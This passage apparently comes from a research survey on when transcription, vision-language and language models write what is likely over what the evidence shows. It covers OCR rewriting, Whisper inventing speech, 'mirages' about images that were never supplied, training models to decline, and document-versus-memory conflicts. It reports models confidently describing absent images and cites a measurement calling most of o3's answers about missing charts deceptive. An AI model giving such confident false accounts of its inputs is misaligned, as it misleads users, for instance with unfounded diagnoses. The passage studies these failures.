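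When Alzahrani and colleagues tested four open models with reasoning, the models improved by only 3.8 points. In Vo and colleagues' data, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then fell, perhaps because models reasoned longest about the hardest questions. Tools for cropping and enlarging the picture look more promising. With access to them, o4-mini answered correctly on about 52% of the questions where it used them, compared with 25% overall, although those questions may have been easier. It used the tools on only 30% of the questions and mostly answered straight away.

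## When do transcription systems write what is likely instead of what is there?

A vision-language model (VLM) transcribes a page one short piece of text at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every continuation is, given the image and the text it has written so far. After "how to solve the", the preceding text alone makes "problem" likely, so if the page shows "prbolem", the model will copy the misspelling only if the evidence from the image is strong enough to outweigh that expectation.

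Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, such as Tesseract and Kraken, assign characters to successive strips of a printed line. They don't use the text they have already produced to predict what comes next, and the length of the line limits how much they can write. Their neural networks process neighbouring strips together, so they can learn which letters often occur side by side, but this prior is far weaker than a language model's.

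Researchers test for evidence override with altered words in clear print, and for gap filling with blurred or covered characters. In gap-filling tests, the correct response is to leave a gap wherever nobody could read the text.

### Altered words in clear print

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, FaithC4, from 1,455 one-page web texts in English, Chinese and Korean. They made altered versions of each page by changing about 5% of the characters. Scrambling turned "standard" into "sdanartd", look-alike letters turned it into "stsndord", and random letters turned it into "xkpmewqi". They then asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages, without mentioning misspellings. The table shows six of the systems on English pages with scrambled words.

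| System | Type | Scrambled words misread | Share of these restored to the usual spelling | Restored, as a share of all scrambled words | Errors on ordinary words, clean page → altered page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general VLM | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | VLM for documents | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% | 0.36% → 1.66% |
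| Qwen3-VL-4B | general VLM | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | VLM for documents | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general VLM | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

The 58.6% for olmOCR-2-7B is a share of its errors. The model copied most scrambled words correctly and restored the usual spelling of about 2.8% of them, or roughly one word per page.

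Most of the errors fell on the ordinary words around the scrambled ones. Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on ordinary words when the page also contained scrambled words. olmOCR-2-7B made about 19 more errors per page on ordinary words, compared with two errors on scrambled ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and this spillover onto ordinary words share a mechanism, because systems that do more of one tend to do more of the other. But the counts include omitted words, so some of the spillover may come from skipped lines. This would also explain why olmOCR-2-7B's error rates on scrambled and ordinary words are so close.

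Lee and colleagues conclude that systems with stronger language priors rewrite more, but they inferred the strength of the priors from the type of system instead of measuring it. Gemini-3-Flash is a general-purpose model, the type they expect to have the strongest prior, yet it restored no scrambled words and made hardly any additional errors. The two models that restored the largest share of their misread words, olmOCR-2-7B and LightOnOCR-2-1B, had both received document training that should have weakened their priors. Size doesn't predict the effect well either. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy on altered pages than the smallest model.

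A strong prior therefore does not cause rewriting if the model extracts enough evidence from the image and weights it properly. Gemini-3-Flash did less well in Korean, where altered words raised its error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Tesseract, a traditional program, misread 40% of Korean words even on clean pages.

### Inside a model that rewrites

To find out where rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word on each of 500 pages. It restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with look-alike letters, but none of the random strings, which don't resemble any word.

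The model's activations for each altered word and for its correct spelling were almost identical in the first third of the model's 36 layers and moved apart from about the middle onwards. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter whose final activations differed least from those for the correct spelling, and none were in the half that differed most.

In some layers, the model also gave altered words up to twice as much attention as correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but that this doesn't change its output. The activations don't establish a cause, though, because the final layer determines the next word. Whenever the model is about to write "standard", its final-layer activations will resemble those for a correctly printed "standard".

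The model also restored short scrambled words more often than long ones: 8–10% of those with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none with more than seven. Scrambling moves more letters in a long word, and each misplaced letter is further evidence against the usual spelling.

Telling two Qwen models not to correct anything removed roughly 30–50% of the additional errors on altered pages, but it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

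Lee and colleagues also tried 150 real documents containing product codes, which a language prior can't predict. Small VLMs that read the pages directly had a median score of 69% for finding the codes, compared with 94% for pipelines that transcribed the pages first. But the pipelines used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, to pick out the codes from the transcripts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reading step.

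### Ancient Greek and Arabic

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-weight VLMs with Kraken and Tesseract on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. On real scans, neither type of system was consistently more accurate. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had median character error rates of 4.1% in Greek and 3.1% in Arabic. One VLM, LightOnOCR-1B, matched Kraken in Greek, while Tesseract did worse than most VLMs in both languages.

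When a VLM misread the letters of an Arabic word, it produced another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. A proofreader is less likely to notice a real but incorrect word than a string of nonsense.

The researchers also printed altered texts. Rearranging the words had little effect on any system. Rearranging the letters raised the VLMs' character error rates by 11 to 42 points and those of the traditional programs by only 3 to 6. This is consistent with VLMs replacing nonsense with real words, but unfamiliar letter sequences may also be harder for them to read.

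For the Greek scans, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the image gain of each piece of output, which is how much the image raised its log-probability. A low gain means the model would probably have written the same thing without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a whole Greek word with another, the median gain was 0.17, compared with 1.40 when it only got an accent or similar mark wrong, so its wrong words came largely from its prior. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for wrong marks, so its fluent wrong words seem to have come from misreading the image rather than ignoring it.

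In Arabic, all three models tested had a lower gain for wrong words than for wrong marks, but the researchers treat this only as a descriptive result.

They also tried to correct the errors without retraining the models. The table shows the change in median character error rate, in percentage points. VCD and M3ID are forms of contrastive decoding, which favours words that the image makes more likely.

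| Language and model | Allow only characters of the right script | VCD | M3ID | Correct the transcript without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | +74.7 | +0.25 | −1.06 | −0.28 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | +62.1 | +0.13 | −1.73 | −0.02 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.09 | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.87 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.11 | −0.50 | +2.91 | +2.38 |

M3ID improved transcription in Greek but made it worse in Arabic, while VCD improved it in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. Greek scores are per page and Arabic scores are per line, so the directions of these changes are comparable but their sizes are not.

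Restricting the script ruined the Greek transcripts partly because it left the models few pieces of text to write with. Qwen3-VL-2B had 769 permitted pieces in Greek and 4,197 in Arabic. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-OCR collapsed in Arabic with 3,426 permitted pieces.

Correcting the transcript with a language model improved four of seven systems in Greek and worsened six of seven in Arabic. The language model had not seen the page, so even where it helped, it was replacing one guess with a better one.

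### When the model compresses the page

Even when a page is clearly printed, the part of a model that writes the text may receive weak evidence. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into as few as 64 visual tokens before its language model transcribes it. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-OCR's precision on ordinary English and on strings of random letters. In Tiny mode, which compresses the most, precision fell from 88.0% on English to 19.8% on random letters. It fell from 95.2% to 42.1% in Small mode, and from 97.9% to 61.7% in Base mode, which keeps the most detail of the three. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. On English pages with a few altered words, DeepSeek-OCR wrote "already" for "ayreadl" and "expected" for a scrambled "repeated".

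Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from hallucination, because a prior alone could not reproduce a particular page. Random letters are also much less predictable than English, so the same number of visual tokens has to carry more information.

The experiment shows that even when a page is legible, the model's compressed version of it can contain too little information to determine the text. Someone who compares the page with the transcript sees that the model overrode legible text, but the language model may be filling in details that the compression removed.

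### Characters that nobody can read

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested gap filling with KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 test cases from documents such as identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, with some characters blurred or covered. A model has to copy the clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. If a blot covers the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful", the required answer has a gap between "Beau" and "ful". A model that writes "Beautiful" is almost certainly right about the word, but if it filled gaps in an identity number the same way, it would invent digits.

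The score measures similarity to the required answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on worked examples, which brought its score to 52.2. Reinforcement learning that rewarded following the rule then raised the score to 58.05. The model's performance on ordinary OCR tasks hardly changed.

These scores don't measure how often a model invents characters. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the clear characters, which should have been easy to read, so the unusual answer format probably lowered its score a lot. The new model learned that format in training, as well as when to leave a gap.

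In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (CER is the character error rate), Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in a real archive. They ran 17 systems on 175 mostly typewritten pages from the files of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Researchers use these files to investigate human-rights abuses. The scans came from microfilm, and many were badly degraded. If a model accepted instructions, they told it not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as "ilegible".

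The VLMs did best by error rate. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional program. Qwen's mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on some pages.

The low median also hid invented text. In a region with no readable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words despite the instruction. Each wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' priors and not from faint traces on the page.

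The models also overrode clearly legible text. They replaced the names of people and countries with other names, and added names to lists. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a seven-letter surname raises the character error rate by at most 0.35 percentage points, but it can put the wrong person's name in a police file.

Spelling corrections were inconsistent. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. "Avejas" is one letter away from the Spanish words for both bees and sheep, so correcting it can mean guessing what the typist meant. Another model, Surya, often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones, probably because it had learned mostly from English. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't measure how often they occur.

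### Words over silence

Speech recognisers can invent text when nobody is speaking. The best-known case is Whisper, an open model from OpenAI that uses a language-model decoder to turn encoded audio into text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings for aphasia research. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful. In one clip, the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he killed a number of people. The inventions were more common for speakers with long pauses, a common symptom of aphasia. No such inventions appeared in smaller tests of competing services.

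A recogniser that adds words to a quiet recording is overriding the evidence, because the recording shows clearly that nobody spoke. Loud noise can mask speech, so words written over it may instead be filling a gap in the evidence. This distinction is easy to ignore in tests because, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, the correct transcript of audio without speech is empty and any text counts as hallucinated.

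*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 recordings without speech. The model wrote words for 62% of recordings of room tone (the faint background noise of an empty room), 97% of music and 90% of other sounds. It wrote at least a punctuation mark for every recording.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues had found that the same model produced text for only 40.3% of such recordings. Part of the gap may be because the two studies used different audio and Zolkepli switched off a safeguard that makes Whisper retry doubtful passages.

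The same invented phrases recur across transcripts. "Thank you for watching" is a common example, presumably because Whisper learned from the subtitles of online videos. On another set of speech-free clips, 54% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched one of 40,891 phrases from earlier hallucinations.

Other recognisers built on language models do the same. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25–29% of files containing only noise. The rate was 4.5% for a model trained to estimate how uncertain the signal was.

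The wording of a question may also encourage a model to invent speech. The benchmark *HalluAudio* (2026) pairs a recording without intelligible speech with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?", which implies that there is a speaker. Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." In *MECAT*'s (2025) examples of silent clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech, while a small Qwen model described someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy".

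*Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can use the activations of Whisper's decoder to separate speech from other sounds, even sounds that Whisper transcribes as coherent words. The activations therefore contain the information needed to leave those sounds untranscribed, but, as with the five-legged animals, the output doesn't reflect it.

One remedy is to train the model on audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had included such audio. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone recordings. But when synthetic voices spoke phrases from the hallucination list, it transcribed only 41.1% of them correctly, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. However, the phrases were in 83 languages, and the Malaysian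 version had become much worse at most languages, which may explain part of the loss.

Zolkepli therefore retrained large-v3 on both speech-free audio with empty transcripts and 22,845 clips in which synthetic voices spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Because the same phrase was right for some clips and wrong for others, the model had to learn which sounds distinguish those clips instead of only learning to write less.

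The best version wrote words on one of the 42 room-tone recordings, compared with 26 for the original, and its accuracy on spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. On real speech-free clips, most of them chosen because they had made Whisper fail, the share with invented words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. A version with the same settings but without the spoken phrases invented words on only 15.0% of these clips, but it transcribed just 51.1% of the phrases correctly. This pair was an exception, since adding the phrases reduced invented words in 31 of 33 pairs. The best version's word error rate on ordinary English speech rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

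## What do models answer when the evidence is missing altogether?

A user who asks a vision-language model about a chest X-ray may forget to attach it, or the upload may fail. The answer can then come only from the model's prior and the wording of the question. The model should say that there is no image, but models often describe one anyway. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as a confident description of an image or other input that the model never received.

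The Phantom-0 test consists of 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", all sent without an image. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

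When a model describes an image that was never provided, an error called a mirage, it overrides the evidence, because the message visibly contains no image. The same happens when a model transcribes words from silence. The details of the described image only fill a gap, since nothing in the message favours a kidney over a heart.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, which implies that there is some, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models noticed the missing image more often in consumer chat interfaces than in developer interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage.

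Some developers have trained their models to avoid mirages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company rewarded its reasoning model for admitting that it could not do a task, including when a request lacked a necessary image. When the model was asked about scientific charts that were not supplied, 9% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. GPT-5 still produced mirages in Phantom-0, including a full report on an absent chest X-ray. The two tests used different questions and criteria, but the training evidently did not cover every case. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's measurements, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on prompts that refer to missing context, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model.

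Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested newer models with black images and with real images unrelated to the question. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty in 76% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 97%. (The published rates, 57.3% and 72.6%, are lower because the denominator includes the quarter of inputs that were valid.) These figures are probably too high, since a response that correctly described the unrelated image could also count as a mirage. When the prompt also asked whether the image was related to the question, the two models wrongly accepted only 15% and 24% of the invalid images. They could often recognise the problem but usually didn't mention it unless asked.

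### A lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that a prompt had one attachment, then asked it to describe the missing medical image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, electrocardiograms, brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common individual outcomes. Some of the frequent diagnoses, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack called STEMI, call for urgent action.

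This tendency may reflect the images the model learned from. Doctors tend to publish images that show something wrong, and patients seldom ask for a diagnosis of a mole that doesn't worry them. But a failed upload provides no information about the patient, so a diagnosis of melanoma is unfounded even if the model's prior accurately reflects published images.

### Correct answers without images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks of visual understanding, with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with images to get a "mirage score". The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 on three of these benchmarks.

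| Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept | Accuracy with images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, another of the six benchmarks, consisted of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images could score about 50% without them by guessing at random, which would be 71% of its original accuracy.

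The wording of benchmark questions can also reveal the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any of the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model they started with came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The trained model must have learned which answers tend to go with which wording. The radiologists had no training on these patterns, so the result shows a weakness in the questions and is little evidence of who reads X-rays better.

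How well models answer without the image depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions with and without images. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, below the 69.9% expected if all five had guessed at random. On open-ended questions, where guessing hardly helps, at least one model was right 17.5% of the time. Images raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only one point on MedXpertQA-MM. That one-point gain is probably too low, because the test cut off long answers and GPT-5.1 gained about 22 points on the same benchmark in the table above.

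High accuracy without images doesn't show that a model ignores the images it receives. If the question and the image point to the same answer, a model that normally uses both will still give that answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues claim only that these benchmarks often can't show whether a model used the image or inferred the answer without it, not that models never use images.

The paper proposes filtering out every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in the three benchmarks, and the last column of the table shows the scores on the rest. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter exaggerates such drops because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, and discards questions that a model could also have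 answered by looking at it.

### What changes when a model knows it is guessing

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

The warning removes no information about the answer, so a model that made the best use of its prior and the question's wording would do equally well with or without it. The drop therefore suggests that GPT-5.1 draws on different cues when the prompt implies that there is an image. Asadi and colleagues propose two modes, a cautious one in which the model reasons from the text and a mirage mode in which it also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. As a result, developers who remove guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

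The experiment doesn't establish what the hidden patterns are. The extra instruction also told the model to rely on its knowledge and give reasons, which may have changed how it reasoned. A prompt in the benchmark's usual form may also help a model recall questions that leaked into its training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which is consistent with this. The comparison covers only one model, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from its behaviour.

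Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest another pair of mechanisms. A model might represent a false image internally and answer from that, or answer from the text alone. They trained probes on the activations of two open models to recognise answers that hardly changed when the image was absent. The probes worked best on radiology questions whose wording gave few clues to the answer, which they interpret as a sign of false internal images. Other differences between the benchmarks could explain the same pattern, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis.

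### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(A | Q, V)],

which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The best possible model that uses the image, θ*, has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both question and image. The best model that ignores the image, θ_text, has a loss of H(A | Q). Their first proposition is that

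L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose an X-ray always settles a yes-or-no question, but the answer is "no" 90% of the time. Ignoring the X-ray then raises the average loss by 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If the answer is "no" 99% of the time, the increase is only 0.06, so learning to use the X-ray lowers the training loss very little.

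Ahmed and colleagues note that their proposition doesn't determine whether training will find a model that uses images or one that ignores them. The model that uses them still has a lower loss unless the images add nothing. They suspect that the language model already predicts many answers so well that the visual part has too little error left to learn from. But even a model that uses every image it receives could still invent an image when given none.

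The second proposition addresses that case. In ordinary training data, every question comes with the image it is about. The loss therefore never depends on p_θ(a | q, ∅), the probabilities the model gives to answers when there is no image, or on its answers about unrelated images. Two models that differ only on such inputs have exactly the same loss. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model averages over the images it would expect with the question:

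p_θ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p_θ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*).

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image v given question q, and v* is the most probable image. The model answers as if it had filled in the missing image with a likely one based on the question.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that these inputs don't affect the loss, but they assume the averaging. Their final approximation also requires one kind of image to be far more probable than the rest. Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses across 200 repeated requests, which fits an average over many images better than a single imagined one. The account would also explain why the answers lean towards disease if most of the training images show disease. It doesn't fully describe GPT-5, because OpenAI included requests with missing images in GPT-5's training.

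### Training models to decline

If mirages persist because training never covers these inputs, the obvious remedy is to include them. Ahmed and colleagues call their method TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). Its first stage adjusts the component that passes image information to the language model, so that each question matches its own image better than others. The second stage trains a small set of added weights in the language model on four versions of each question:

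- with the correct image, where the target is the answer;
- with a black image, where the target is a statement that the image is blank;
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another X-ray, where the target is a statement that it doesn't show what the question asks about;
- with a wrong image of a different kind, which has the same target.

They applied the method to ten open models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of the image the model had actually received. The rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. The judge was somewhat too strict. In a sample from one run, the rate fell from 44.8% to 13.9% by its count and from 39.4% to 11.8% by human labels.

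The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

| Image with the question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | false abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

About 86% of the remaining mirages involved the wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. These are hard to detect because the image may look exactly as the question leads one to expect. Two human annotators also found them difficult, disagreeing on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with black images.

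The main drawback was false abstention, where a model declines to answer although it has the correct image. In the four Qwen runs, the false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of any run, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid questions. Much of this variation reflects how readily a model declines, which a developer can adjust afterwards. In one Qwen run, making the first word of the refusal less likely reduced false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. How much false abstention is acceptable depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user.

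Further tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which training examples matter. Training only on questions with correct images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 91.6%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 77.3%. These results support the claim that models need examples in which the evidence itself is missing, although some of the learning carries over. TIDE also reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, a benchmark outside its training data, with almost no change in accuracy.

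Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about a loss that compares the correct image with several wrong ones. It scores each image by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer:

s(v) = log p_θ(a | q, v) − log p_θ(a | q, ∅).

The loss is low when the correct image has the highest score. A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so it can't minimise both this loss and the ordinary one if images carry some information about the answers. But the term for the missing image is the same for every candidate and cancels out of the comparison, so the loss doesn't train the model in what to do when it has no image.

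When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with this loss, its mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The theorem doesn't cover the first stage of TIDE, which instead compares representations of the question and the image. Used alone, that stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In an early version of the experiment, the second stage alone reduced the mirage rate from 75.9% to 9.7%, and both stages together reduced it to 9.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the examples with refusals as targets.

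## When a document contradicts what a language model remembers, which wins?

Language models often answer questions from a supplied document, such as a web page found by a search engine. The document may contradict what the model learned in training. To study such conflicts, researchers ask a model a question without a document and record its answer. Then they ask again with a document that gives a different answer.

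Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". That answer is correct about what happened in 1917, but it is an evidence override if the user wants to know what the passage says.

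### Stubborn models and receptive ones

The early results seemed to conflict. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models to answer questions from passages, and the models kept the memorised answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write fluent passages that contradicted the tested model's answer, whether or not that answer was right, and most models switched to the passage's answer. When GPT-4 received two such passages and gave either its original answer or theirs, it kept its original only 8.9% of the time. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, separated cases in which only the model's memory was right from cases in which only the text was right. GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong text's answer 60.8% of the time, but kept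 a wrong answer against a correct text only 4.1% of the time.

Differences in how researchers made the contradicting texts explain much of the disagreement between studies. Swapping one name in a passage leaves the rest pointing to the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the edited text calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. They tested the same models on name-swapped texts and on fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout. The models stuck to their remembered answers far more often when given the name-swapped texts.

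When GPT-4 received one passage supporting the answer it remembered and one contradicting it, it chose the remembered answer 65.4% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But if the two passages are equally convincing, they cancel out, and by Bayes' rule the answer the model already thought more probable remains more probable.

### Commitment, familiarity and instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies mixed together three situations. If the model only receives a document, the outcome depends mainly on how coherent the document is. If the model has already stated its own answer, the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact. If the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most.

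The experiments used 450 questions, many about films and books, and one-sentence documents that gave a false answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" and "well-known" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in training. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions.

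| Model | Document alone | After stating its own answer, obscure facts | After stating its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

The claim about coherence rests on the earlier studies, and the experiments did not test it. The effect of familiarity is clear in every model except Gemini. Deferring to the document on obscure facts may be sensible, because the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without one.

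The effect of commitment is harder to isolate because the message after the model's stated answer began "New source disagrees", which also alerted the model to the conflict. DeepSeek's low figures overstate its resistance, since about a quarter of its replies in that test gave neither answer.

Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all the models gave its answer every time. The opposite instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so it gave the models information about the document's reliability as well as which source to use.

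### When the task calls for one source

Instructions work less well when the answer takes more than copying. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflict the same and changed the task. Contradictions hardly affected models that only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When models had to answer multiple-choice questions using only what the passage implied, they all did worse if the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when the passage agreed. Jeripity Venkata's models may have followed the document perfectly because they could copy the answer from a single sentence.

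Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Interference therefore occurred in both directions, since GPT-5.2's memory also affected its answers when it should have used only the passage.

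The plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passage could also be right. When GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, its answer may therefore still have been defensible, and the fall to 33.7% does not mean that it usually accepted falsehoods.

Strengthening the passage can help with one task and harm another. Adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's view improved answers meant to come from the passage but worsened answers meant to come from memory.

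The same conflict can affect a model that grades other models' answers. GPT-4o had to check whether answers matched a reference answer. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". Another model's answer agreed but repeated a passage's advice to use motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

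### A familiar meaning after redefinition

A prior can also weaken the effect of a document without changing the answer. Wang (2026) measured this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with a test modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". Under the definition, the answer should be "forest", but the ordinary meaning suggests "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" throughout with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class".

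For each prompt, Wang calculated

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital).

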